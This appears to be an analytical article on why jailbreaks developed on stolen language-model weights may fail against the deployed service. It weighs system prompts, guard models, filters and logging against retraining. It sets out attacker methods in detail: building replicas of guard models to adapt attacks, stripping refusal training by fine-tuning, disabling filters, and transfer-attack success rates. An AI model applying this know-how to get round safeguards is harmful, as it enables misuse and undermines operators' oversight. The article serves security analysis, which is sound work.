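# System prompts, filters and guard models as the difference between a stolen AI model and the deployed system

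## What is taken with the weights and what stays with the operator

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, produced by training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, inspect it and alter it. An AI company's customers don't hold the weights. They use a deployed system, which consists of the weights and a wrapper. The wrapper is everything the company puts around the weights, such as hidden instructions, programs that check requests and answers, account controls and monitoring. Someone who steals the weights can run them alone, as a bare model, but may not have any of the wrapper.

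Suppose a thief working offline on a stolen copy of a model finds a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help it ought to refuse. The thief tries it with a hundred harmful questions and gets a hundred answers, an attack success rate of 100 per cent. The thief then opens an account with the live service and sends the same text to the model of the same name, but gets a hundred refusals. Either the live weights differ from the stolen ones, or something in the wrapper stopped the attack, or both. The thief can't easily tell which from outside, because a refusal often looks much the same whichever part of the system produced it.

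### The path of one request

Operators arrange their systems differently, and a consumer app, a developer interface (API) and a government deployment of the same model may have different parts. Still, following a single request from the user's keyboard to the operator's archive reveals most of the parts that matter.

The operator's servers first check whether the account is valid and paid for, whether the operator has suspended it, and whether the operator knows who is behind it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, count such "know your customer" checks among the tools that developers of closed models have because all traffic runs through an interface they control. A thief of the weights does not get these checks and does not need them, since the copy runs for anyone with the hardware. On the live service, a suspended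 account can end an attack before any model processes the input. But a determined party can get past the checks, if a US government accusation is right. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six Chinese companies of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024, partly through proxies that got around geographic restrictions. According to the agencies, these companies were after the models' general abilities, not forbidden answers.

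Next the operator's software puts the system prompt, a set of instructions about how the model should behave, before the user's text. The user usually can't see these instructions. The model processes them and the request as one sequence, so its computation on the user's text depends on the system prompt. If a thief tuned a jailbreak without a system prompt, the model will therefore process it differently on the live service, even if the weights are identical. This might stop the jailbreak from working or make no difference, and only experiments can show which.

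The system prompt is not in the weights, so a thief who takes the weights does not get it. But it is hard to keep secret, and system prompts do leak. RAND, an American research organisation, pointed out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a model's architecture (the structure that the weights fill in) is much harder to guard than the weights because it is so much smaller, small enough for an engineer to memorise. A few pages of instructions are even easier to steal.

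The request then reaches the input filter. This is often a guard model, a separate and typically much smaller model that classifies requests as allowed or disallowed. A thief who took only the main model's weights does not have the guard model's weights. In the opening case, the thief developed the jailbreak against the main model alone, so nothing in that process made the text look harmless to a second model with different training. The operator also chooses how strict the filter is, and that setting stays with the operator. A stricter setting catches more attacks but raises the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

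One of RAND's urgent recommendations is that developers move all copies of their weights onto a small number of closely guarded systems. This is sensible advice against theft in general, but if a company keeps its guard models on the same systems, an intruder may steal both the main model and the guard models.

The main model comes after the filter, and the thief has the same model as the operator, at least as of the day of the theft. That includes its refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The results of this training are stored entirely in the weights, so the stolen copy also refuses at first, and a thief whose jailbreak works on the copy has already overcome that training. If the jailbreak then fails on the deployed system and the live weights are the same, refusal training alone cannot explain the failure, although it may act differently when a system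 prompt precedes the request. Some operators add activation probes, small classifiers that read the main model's internal states and so depend on both the weights and the wrapper.

An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, or while it appears on the screen, and can cut it off halfway. Someone who steals the weights does not get this filter either. Output filters make failed attacks especially easy to misread, because a jailbreak may get the main model to write out the disallowed answer while the user receives nothing. If this happens on every attempt, the attack success rate is zero against the deployed system but 100 per cent against the model inside it.

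The last step is logging and review. The operator records requests and answers, and software or staff later check them for misuse. This does little against a first request, which may be over before anyone looks, but it helps against later ones because by then the operator may have closed the account or changed a filter. A thorough intruder can copy filters and system prompts, which are files, but can't take review, because it is work the operator does on its own servers and traffic.

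### When the live weights are not the stolen weights

The wrapper is not the only thing that could have stopped the jailbreak. A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, and the live model does not. The operator may have:

- trained the model further since then, perhaps on examples of just this sort of attack;
- put a newer version behind the same product name, or gone back to an older one;
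- compressed the weights to make the service cheaper to run;
- set up the service so that some requests go to a different model altogether.

The thief may also have copied the wrong version of the model, such as an intermediate one from before the last rounds of refusal training. In that case, the jailbreak has only worked against a model with weaker refusals than the one the public uses.

These changes are routine. Casper and colleagues give the example of GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated in April 2025. OpenAI restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Anyone with a copy of the updated weights would then have been studying a model that the public no longer used. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which was downloaded more than three million times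 a month. OpenAI can publish a successor to it but cannot change or withdraw the copies that people already have.

A failed attack always has possible explanations other than the wrapper, and the wrapper becomes a weaker explanation as more time passes after the theft. If a jailbreak fails the day after the theft, that suggests the wrapper stopped it, but a failure a year later could have almost any cause.

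### What a copy gives an attacker

Security researchers sort attacks by the access they require. With white-box access, the attacker has the weights and can watch the model's internal states. The attacker can then measure how each small change to an input shifts the probability of a forbidden answer, and search automatically for changes that raise it. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. An attacker with a copy can also fail any number of times unnoticed, whereas each failure on a live service costs money and leaves a trace in the operator's logs.

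The thief in the opening case has white-box access to the main model (or to an old version of it) and black-box access to the wrapper. A transfer attack is an attack developed on one model and used on another. Researchers usually study transfer between models that different companies trained, where the attacker has to hope that the two share a weakness. The thief starts from a much better position, because the target's main model may be the same as the stolen one. Somebody who has only distilled the target, that is, trained a separate model on its answers, is somewhere in between, because the imitation has different weights and may or may not share the original's weaknesses.

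However, a failed transfer attack is weak evidence of the wrapper's strength, because the attacker designed the jailbreak without accounting for any wrapper. The harder test is an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack against the particular defence in place. The thief can become one by putting a guessed or leaked system prompt in front of the copy, training a stand-in for the guard model, and practising on this replica before sending anything to the live service. The thief can then use each refusal from the live service to correct the replica. A wrapper that stops every jailbreak imported from a bare copy may do much worse after a month of this, which is why companies pay for red-teaming, authorised attempts to defeat their own safeguards. It also matters whether the attacker ends up with a universal jailbreak, which works across most questions in a domain, or has to start afresh with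 each question.

### Why the wrapper does not protect the copy

The wrapper matters for attacks on the operator's service, but it does not restrict misuse of the stolen copy. The filters are separate programs called by the operator's server software, and the weights don't include that call, so a thief can run the model unfiltered by not installing them. Casper and colleagues write that filters supplied with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, are "trivial" for the user to disable. A thief is technically in the same position as someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, but without the documentation.

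A stolen copy includes the model's refusal training, but a thief who can retrain the model can remove it by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on chosen examples. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that tamper-resistant training can at best make this laborious. Thousands of open-weight text models already circulate in versions fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Casper and colleagues are more hopeful about keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Filtering out entire areas of science seems to give more lasting protection than filtering out things like toxic language, though one attempt at data filtering with gpt-oss was ineffective.

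A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model, according to a 2024 RAND report that drew on interviews with 32 experts. RAND treats the weights as the combined product of a model's expensive inputs, which are data, algorithms and computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids that expense. RAND names only two further requirements for using the model "without restrictions or monitoring". One is the architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The other is the computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That figure understates the difficulty, because weights that fill terabytes will not run on a laptop, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could overcome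 this without great trouble.

Criminals can get open-weight models without stealing them. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November 2026 that hackers are drawn to these models because they can run them locally and configure them as they like. They cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

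A thief with the hardware to run the stolen model can get forbidden answers from the copy and doesn't need the live service. The live service is still useful to a thief who lacks the hardware or wants a newer model than the one stolen. Because a jailbreak is only text, a thief can also pass it on to any number of people who don't have the weights. A wrapper that defeats jailbreaks developed on stolen copies protects against these people, but it doesn't restrict what the thief does with the copy.

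### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of mid-November 2026, no leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder took the weights of one of its best closed models. The public record does include leaks and some near misses.

RAND counted one case by 2024, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Someone who obtains leaked weights can study the model offline just as well as someone who steals them.

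Two years later, Alper wrote in a Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few cases of stolen weights were known, in contrast to the many reports of distillation. The report covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House select committee on China, asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to get at their weights illegally. Khanna had to ask for this data despite his position, which suggests that the small number of publicly known cases is poor evidence of how often weights are stolen.

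The closest case to a confirmed theft is that of Fireworks AI, a supplier that runs models for other companies. It suffered two breaches in October 2026, and accounts differ on what the attackers got. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets and "other AI-related data". Inc. Russia, summarising the company's statement of 9 November, lists model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the attackers in the earlier breach gained access to partially created models in some cases. If the attackers did take weights, these may well have been customers' own versions of open-weight models, since the company's business is giving developers access to open models. None of the three accounts mentions the weights of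 a closed frontier model.

A letter from the office of US Representative Latta mentions another incident, in which unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's restricted model Mythos through an outside vendor's systems. The letter states that the weights were not stolen. The users had gained access to a running model, and an operator can withdraw that kind of access.

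## Theory: dividing a failed attack between changed weights and added safeguards

No theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed, so there is no known case that shows why a thief's jailbreak failed on the live service. Probability theory shows which measurements are needed to explain such a failure, and why two people with the same measurements might still disagree about the cause.

### From request to answer

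Because an attack has to get past the input filter, the main model and the output filter in turn, its probability of success is a product:

P(success) = P(request passes the input filter) × P(live weights comply under the system prompt, given that the request passed) × P(answer passes the output filter, given that the model complied)

This holds for any system with these three stages, however well they work. Account checks would add another factor at the front, the probability that the account is still open, which tends to fall as an attacker keeps trying.

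The middle factor in this formula is the model's compliance rate on requests that got past the filter, which may be quite different from its rate on all requests. For example, a request disguised heavily enough to pass the filter may also be too garbled for the main model to answer usefully. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a paper on how much credit guard models deserve for refusals, applies this condition by counting the model's own refusals only among prompts that the guard let through.

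A common shortcut is to multiply the rates at which attacks get past each part alone. In an illustration in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the model refuses 60 per cent of direct attacks, the input classifier stops 70 per cent and the output filter stops 50 per cent, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 per cent, get through. Both the rates and the independence of the layers are assumptions. In another case from the same illustration, the attack is hidden in a document that the system retrieves, and the input classifier doesn't check retrieved documents. Adding the classifier then lowers the attack's success rate only from 80 to 76 per cent.

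The thief knows none of the three factors. The thief has used the stolen copy to measure how often the old weights comply when there is no system prompt or filter, but that rate is not one of the factors. The factors also don't divide neatly between the weights and the wrapper. The system prompt is part of the wrapper but affects the middle factor. The live weights also affect the last factor, because they write the answer that the output filter checks, and a model that gives vaguer answers may get more of them past the filter.

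### Four versions of the system

A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of changed weights from that of added safeguards. Researchers would take the jailbreaks that worked on the stolen copy and run them unchanged, with the same harmful questions, against the old and new weights, each with and without today's safeguards. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Bare | Wrapped |
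|---|---|---|
| Old weights (the stolen version) | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| New weights (the live version) | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The thief can fill in only the top left and bottom right cells, which give a 0.85 drop in success. The operator can fill in all four. Outside researchers can too if they build their own wrapper around open-weight models, but their result applies to that wrapper and not to a company's. The 0.60 represents how well jailbreaks carry over from one version of the weights to the next, which only experiments can establish.

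How much of the 0.85 drop is due to the weights depends on which change we make first. If we change the weights first, success falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and adding the wrapper then lowers it to 0.05, so the weights account for 0.30 and the wrapper for 0.55. If we add the wrapper first, success falls from 0.90 to 0.09, and changing the weights then lowers it to 0.05, so the wrapper accounts for 0.81 and the weights for 0.04. Both calculations are correct, but the weights' share is more than seven times larger in the first.

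The order matters because many attempts would fail against either change alone. Suppose that the two changes together stop exactly those attempts that at least one of them would stop by itself. Of 100 attempts, then:

- 10 fail even on the stolen copy;
- 4 fail only because of the new weights;
- 55 fail only because of the wrapper;
- 26 would fail because of either;
- 5 succeed.

Whichever change we count first gets all of the 26.

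One compromise is to average the two orders, which gives the weights 0.17 and the wrapper 0.68, in effect splitting the 26 attempts equally. Forecasters have the same problem when several model inputs have changed since the last run. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that replacing the inputs one at a time always accounts for the whole gap between the runs, but the order can materially change each input's share. Averaging over every possible order gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players.

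This average is well established in economics. According to *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025), it is the only method with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, the order of removal doesn't affect them, a factor that never changes the outcome gets a share of zero, and the shares scale with the outcome. The drawback is the number of cells. Two factors need four, but separate shares for the weights, the system prompt, the input filter and the output filter would need sixteen, each a different version of the system. Audoly and colleagues suggest grouping factors to reduce this number, and the table does so by treating the wrapper as one factor.

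There is also a case for not splitting the shared part. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, gives the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A one-at-a-time calculation credits all the pleasure of drinking it to whichever is added second. Naszodi prefers to report the joint effect separately, which here means 0.30 for the weights, 0.81 for the wrapper and an overlap of 0.26 to subtract. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) treats listing the interactions and assigning shares as different tasks, and the Shapley value does only the second. For security, the list seems more useful than the shares, because it shows the 26 attempts on which the operator has a spare defence, while the averaged shares of 0.17 and 0.68 do not.

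The comparison also depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. The new weights cut the attack success rate by 30 points on the bare model but by only 4 points behind the wrapper. As a proportion, they cut it by a third on the bare model and by slightly more, 44 per cent, behind the wrapper. Proportions suit a system in which an attack's chances of passing each stage multiply, but the reduction in forbidden answers reaching users depends on the percentage-point drop.

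### What "main difference" can mean

In the invented table, the wrapper accounts for more of the difference than the weights do on any reasonable reading, since its smallest share is 0.55 and the weights' largest is 0.30. Removing the wrapper from today's service would raise the attack's success rate from 0.05 to 0.60, while putting the stolen weights behind today's wrapper would raise it only to 0.09.

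With other figures, the phrase "main difference" loses its meaning. Suppose the new weights had a bare success rate of 0.20 and the old weights a wrapped rate of 0.15, with the other two cells unchanged. Counting the weights first would attribute 0.70 of the drop to the weights and 0.15 to the wrapper, while counting the wrapper first would attribute 0.10 to the weights and 0.75 to the wrapper. The averages would be 0.40 for the weights and 0.45 for the wrapper, making the wrapper the "main" difference by a margin too small to matter. It would be more accurate to say that either change alone would produce most of the drop.

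When a model has been stolen, there is some reason to count the wrapper's effect first, because the operator probably had a wrapper in place on the day of the theft and any retraining came later. But operators also tighten their filters over time, and when they do, the dates don't settle the order.

A strong wrapper also makes the effect of changing the weights hard to measure. With 100 independent attempts per cell, the standard error of the difference between 0.09 and 0.05 is about 0.036, almost as large as the 0.04 difference. A researcher who tested only wrapped systems could easily conclude that retraining had achieved nothing, even though it had stopped a third of the successful attacks on the bare model.

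The experiment also depends on what "bare" means. When someone removes a system prompt, the software may run without one or insert a default. Switching off a filter may let everything through, or it may block everything the filter would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, tested this on a gateway that screens AI agents' calls to outside tools for hidden malicious instructions. Using 25,000 prompts, they found that switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how they defined "off". When they left the stage running and fixed its verdict instead, its verdicts could affect at most 152 decisions. Even a much stronger classifier in the same position barely changed the results, because other rules decided what happened to most of the inputs it judged.

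For the four cells, the cleanest way to neutralise a filter is probably to leave it in place and make it always return "allowed". The filter then blocks nothing, and the rest of the system is unchanged.

### Two layers and one input

The overlap between weights and wrapper has a counterpart inside the wrapper, where two filters may stop the same attacks and miss the same attacks. Let p₁ be the share of attacks that get past the first layer, and p₂ the share that get past the second. If both layers check the same input, the share that gets past both is, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write it:

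p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. If the layers fail independently, ρ is zero and the formula reduces to multiplying their failure rates. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, ρ is positive and more attacks get through.

Suppose each layer misses 20 per cent of attacks. At ρ = 0, 4 per cent of attacks get past both layers. At ρ = 0.6, 13.6 per cent do, more than three times as many. An attack that gets past the first layer then has a 68 per cent chance of getting past the second, compared with 20 per cent if the layers were independent. The second layer is still worth having because it stops about a third of the attacks the first one misses, but an operator who multiplied the two miss rates would have expected it to stop four fifths.

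Littlewood and Strigini, who studied backup systems in safety engineering, argue in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that claims of independent failure (ρ = 0) are "rarely (if ever) correct", so two components that each fail once in a thousand times do not make a system that fails once in a million. Receiving the same inputs is enough to produce a positive correlation. Suppose that half of all attacks are crude and each layer misses 5 per cent of these, while the other half are subtle and each layer misses 35 per cent. Each layer then misses 20 per cent overall, and if their failures were independent, both would miss 4 per cent. Instead, both miss 6.25 per cent, even if the layers have nothing else in common.

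Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether multiplying two layers' miss rates predicts how often both fail, using 560 proposed actions by AI agents that a safeguard should block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent. Multiplication predicts that both would miss the same action in 1.1 per cent of cases, but this happened in 5.2 per cent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Yang also paired one judge with a list of fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4 per cent alone. Both layers in this pair missed 1.3 per cent of the actions, close to the predicted 1.4. Multiplication therefore seems safer when the two layers work in very different ways. Littlewood and Strigini go further and recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. If designers managed this perfectly, two layers that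 each miss 20 per cent would have a ρ of −0.25 and would never fail together.

A low ρ can wrongly suggest that two layers complement each other fairly well. When one layer is much stricter than the other, ρ cannot get close to 1. If the strict layer misses 5 per cent of attacks and the lax one 50 per cent, ρ can be at most about 0.23. At that value, every attack that passes the strict layer also passes the lax one, so the lax layer adds nothing.

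The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. In a deployed system, the layers run in sequence, and some change what later layers receive. For example, a system prompt changes the answer that the output filter checks.

### Three ways to measure a stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed's main theoretical contribution is to separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Behaviour-level co-vulnerability is the extent to which attackers can get the same harmful requests past each layer when they may write a new attack for each one.
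- Prompt-level co-failure is the extent to which two layers fail on one and the same text. This is what the formula with ρ describes.
- The assembled-stack residual is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole pipeline at once, which is what an operator actually wants to know.

Suppose one layer blocks text that looks like gibberish and another blocks text about dangerous subjects. An attacker finds a garbled version of a harmful question that gets past the subject filter, and a fluent version that gets past the gibberish filter. By the first measure, the layers share a weakness, because the question can get past each of them. But each version is blocked by the other layer, so the layers never fail together on these two versions. Neither measurement shows whether the assembled stack holds, which depends on whether some third version gets past both layers and still obtains the answer,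 and on whether the attacker finds it.

The opposite mismatch can also occur. A shared set of test prompts may include texts that get past both layers, even for questions on which separate searches against each layer ran out of time. Both layers would then often fail together on these prompts, although the separate searches had found few weaknesses that the layers share.

The full stack may resist attacks better than single-layer tests suggest, because one text has to get past every layer at once, which can be much harder than getting past each separately. It may also do worse, because the layers can interfere with one another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, combining the single-layer results overestimated the stack's safety wherever they could measure a difference.

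When the four-cell comparison uses jailbreaks from the stolen copy, every version of the system receives the same texts. The results can show why those texts fail, but they don't measure what an attacker could achieve by developing jailbreaks directly against the assembled system.

### Attacks made without the wrapper and attacks made for it

A success rate of 0.05 in the bottom right cell would show that the wrapper and the new weights together stop most attacks made without knowledge of the wrapper, but not that they stop attackers who adapt. The 0.05 is an average over a fixed set of texts, while an adaptive attacker looks for the best text they can find within a budget of time, money and attempts. That attacker can start with the imported jailbreaks and keep any that work, so adapting shouldn't lower the success rate on the same questions unless the extra attempts get the account closed.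 The unadapted rate is therefore best read as a minimum for a persistent attacker's success rate.

Of the three factors in the product, the thief working on a bare copy raised only the old model's compliance. An adaptive attacker can work on all three, though raising one may lower another, because a rewrite that gets a request past the filter may also make the model's answer less useful. Even without adapting, an attacker whose attack works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A low success rate per attempt is therefore less reassuring than it appears, although real attempts aren't independent and an operator may suspend the account before the twentieth.

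It would make sense to fill in the four cells twice, first with imported jailbreaks and then with attacks developed against each version of the system. Suppose (again with invented figures) that the second round gave 0.95 for the old weights and 0.90 for the new weights when bare, and 0.40 and 0.35 when wrapped. The weights would then account for 0.05 of the fall and the wrapper for 0.55, whichever we counted first. The wrapper's share of the total fall would rise from 80 per cent on the averaged figures to 92 per cent. It would be the main difference between the copy and the service but still a poor defence, because 35 per cent of attacks would succeed against the new weights even with the wrapper in place.

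Some security specialists doubt that probabilities apply to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the attacker's intentions may be definite, but the defender doesn't know them, and probability is the right way to express that uncertainty. They concede that intrusions follow a different pattern after someone finds a hole, because others may then exploit it intensively until the operator fixes it. Alotaibi and Ahmed object that models of joint failure in backup systems assume a fixed distribution of inputs, whereas here an opponent chooses the inputs and can look for what the layers have in common.

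These positions are compatible if every probability comes with a description of the attacker. Both ρ and a single layer's miss rate can change with the attacker. The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, for example, let through 3 per cent of one kind of adaptive attack and 19 per cent of another. Yang, whose test actions did not adapt to the safeguards, warns operators not to treat near-independence as protection from an attack aimed at the cases that both layers miss. The rules and the judge together missed only 7 of 560 actions, but an attacker who worked out what those 7 had in common could send only actions of that kind.

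## Experiments that change only the weights

A stolen copy goes out of date as soon as the operator retrains the original. To find out how much protection retraining alone gives, researchers develop jailbreaks on one set of weights and try them on another, with no wrapper around either. These experiments fill the two cells without a wrapper in the four-cell comparison. Outsiders can't run them on successive versions of a closed model, so they use open-weight models and often make the second version themselves.

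Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested a situation close to the thief's. They fine-tuned eight publicly available chat models, each with 7 to 13 billion weights, separately on five ordinary datasets (two of general instructions, two of coding tasks and one of maths problems), producing forty fine-tuned models. Their hypothetical attacker has the original model's weights but knows only that the fine-tuned model was made from it, and can't query the fine-tuned model. Without a jailbreak, both the original and the fine-tuned models refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test, so the fine-tuning had not undone the refusal training.

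### How much of an attack survives fine-tuning

Tan and colleagues designed a new attack to transfer from ancestor to descendant models. They compared it with twelve older attacks, including GCG, an automatic search that needs white-box access and is a common baseline. A jailbreak counted as transferred only if it worked on both models. The table gives success rates in per cent on 100 harmful requests, and each figure for descendants is an average over five descendant models.

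| Ancestor | New attack, on the ancestor | New attack, on descendants | GCG, on the ancestor | GCG, on descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87 | 69.6 | 45 | 24.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 82 | 62.6 | 24 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96 | 75.8 | 34 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 100 | 89.0 | 43 | 17.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 92 | 71.0 | 48 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 86.2 | 54 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 100 | 67.2 | 64 | 24.4 |
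| Baichuan 2 7B | 99 | 85.6 | 72 | 39.6 |
| Average | 94.5 | 75.9 | 48.0 | 21.9 |

On average, the new attack lost about a fifth of its success and GCG lost more than half. The other eleven older attacks lost between 32 and 58 per cent. Changing the weights therefore protects much less against an attacker who planned for the change. In the new attack, the attacker first fine-tunes a few practice versions of the ancestor, which anyone with stolen weights and some hardware could do. With one practice version, 59 per cent of requests succeeded on a Llama 2 descendant, compared with 67 per cent with three. After this preparation, producing a jailbreak took about three minutes of computing.

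Tan and colleagues also ran GCG directly on the descendants, with full access to their weights. It succeeded on 49.8 per cent of requests, slightly more than the 48 per cent it achieved on the ancestors. Ordinary fine-tuning had changed which texts worked but had not made the models harder to attack, so an attacker with the weights could develop new texts.

A thief who lacks the new weights can usually still open an account and query the model. When the attacker could query the Llama 2 7B descendants, the new attack's average success rose from 69.6 to 79.4 per cent, compared with 87 per cent on the ancestor. Query access thus recovered more than half of the success lost to the change of weights. However, these queries went to a bare model with no account monitoring.

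The new attack's loss of a fifth is a rough figure because Tan and colleagues prepared separate texts for each descendant, so the rates on ancestors and descendants may not come from exactly the same jailbreaks. The success rates also include some vague or incomplete answers. Two annotators read 50 answers that the automatic judge had counted as successes and found specific, usable harmful content in 37.

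### Which changes to the weights matter

The fine-tuning task made surprisingly little difference to the new attack's success. Averaged over the eight ancestors, the success rate ranged from 73 per cent on the descendants trained on one of the general datasets to 78 per cent on those trained on maths. The choice of ancestor mattered far more, with averages from 63 to 89 per cent. Training on maths may have disturbed the jailbreaks least because maths has little to do with refusals. But the maths dataset was also the smallest, at 8,000 examples, and probably changed the weights least.

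Compressing the weights had almost no effect on the new attack's success rate. The attack succeeded on 75 per cent of requests to the uncompressed descendants for one task, and on 74 and 76 per cent under two forms of compression. If an operator has only compressed a model since the theft, this has probably not made the thief's jailbreaks much less effective.

Training on human preferences, which companies use to make answers more helpful and less harmful, did more. An extra round of it reduced the rate on the same descendants from 75 to 67 per cent. Tan and colleagues then tried three kinds of retraining aimed at safety:

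- Adding 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals to the fine-tuning data reduced the average over all forty descendants from 76 to 65 per cent.
- Adding 1,000 examples that spell out the intent behind a request reduced it to 60 per cent.
- A method called circuit breakers, which alters the model's internal states to disrupt harmful answers, reduced it to 59 per cent.

All three did better than safety instructions placed before the request, which left the rate at about 70 per cent. But none of them involved training the model on the attack itself. A company that has seen a particular jailbreak in its logs can train the model to refuse that exact text, and may well do better against it.

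### Attacks from an ancestor and attacks from a stranger

Stealing a model's weights gives an attacker much advantage over downloading an open-weight model only if jailbreaks developed on the stolen weights transfer better. Tan and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually transferred best from a model's own ancestor, but how much better depended on the attack. Their new attack often succeeded on more than 60 per cent of requests even when the jailbreaks were developed on an unrelated model. Jailbreaks developed on Llama 2 13B did much worse, with an average success rate of about 37 per cent on other models' descendants. In one case, jailbreaks developed on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own.

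Ancestry mattered much more for GCG. Jailbreaks developed with GCG on Llama 2 7B and a second model, Vicuna, succeeded on 40 per cent of requests to descendants of Llama 2 7B. They averaged 9 per cent on descendants of the other seven models. The rate was only 0.6 per cent for descendants of Llama 2 13B, the larger model in the same series, so models with the same maker and name do not necessarily share weaknesses.

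Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, tested whether prompt injection attacks developed on one model also work on a model based on the next release. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. An attack succeeded if the model began its answer with a set word, and none of the attacks asked for harmful knowledge. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to ignore hidden instructions, then developed a single attack text that worked on 75.3 per cent of 198 new test cases. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B with a later form of the same defence, the text worked 63.9 per cent of the time, or about 85 per cent as often. Texts developed on defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked on the Llama 3.1 model.

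Standard GCG also scored zero on the target, but it had already scored zero on the first model, so it had no working attack to transfer. Finding the successful text required snapshots of the first model saved during its defensive training. A thief who also takes unfinished versions of a model may therefore find stronger attacks. The 63.9 per cent can't be used as a rate for forbidden answers, because ignoring a planted instruction and refusing a dangerous question are different behaviours, and attacks on one may transfer better than attacks on the other.

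Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 10,329 jailbreak texts on 20 open-weight models from three families. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the source model and if the two models represented ordinary text similarly. The researchers measured similarity by how often the same harmless prompts were most alike in both models' internal representations. No highly similar pair shared few jailbreaks, though some dissimilar pairs shared many. They then made three pairs more similar by training one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, after which jailbreaks developed on the imitation transferred better. An attacker can therefore gain some of the advantage of stolen weights by sending the target only harmless requests. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers need safeguards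 outside the weights, such as separate classifiers.

Transfer can also be easier in one direction than the other. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found that GCG jailbreaks transferred better from a small Llama model, which was harder to attack, to a small Qwen model than in the other direction. If this holds more widely, it favours an operator who has strengthened the model's refusals since the theft, because jailbreaks developed on the stolen version would have to transfer to a model that is harder to attack.

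### From light fine-tuning to a new release

Suppose a thief has 100 jailbreaks that work on the stolen copy, and the operator has since given the live model a light update. On Tan and colleagues' figures, between 40 and 80 of them would still work if only the weights had changed. After retraining aimed at safety, about 60 of the strongest kind would still work. If the live system refused all 100, that would therefore be very hard to explain by a light update alone.

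This estimate is more reliable for the first weeks or months after a theft than for later periods. Tan and colleagues' main fine-tuning runs passed through each dataset once, which took about 45 minutes on eight processors for a 7-billion-weight model. They also varied the length and strength of training for one Llama 2 descendant and found that the new attack's success was largely stable, but this was still fine-tuning on one small dataset. The next release of a frontier model may have a different architecture, new training data and months of training against known jailbreaks. If it shares no weights with its predecessor, the thief's copy is more like an unrelated model than an earlier version of the same one. The results for unrelated models range from zero to more than 60 per cent, too wide a range to be much use as a forecast.

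The evidence is also limited for larger models. The largest that Tan and colleagues attacked have 70 billion weights, and the new attack succeeded on 55 to 59 per cent of requests to their descendants. That is lower than for most of the smaller models, but without the matching rates on the ancestors, nobody can tell whether the jailbreaks transferred less well or were weaker to begin with. Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned these models by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, which takes less computing power, and they warn that their findings may not hold for full fine-tuning at this scale.

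A frontier company could close these gaps by developing jailbreaks on one of its retired models and counting how many still work on its current model without the system prompt, filters and guard models.

### Making the weights differ on purpose

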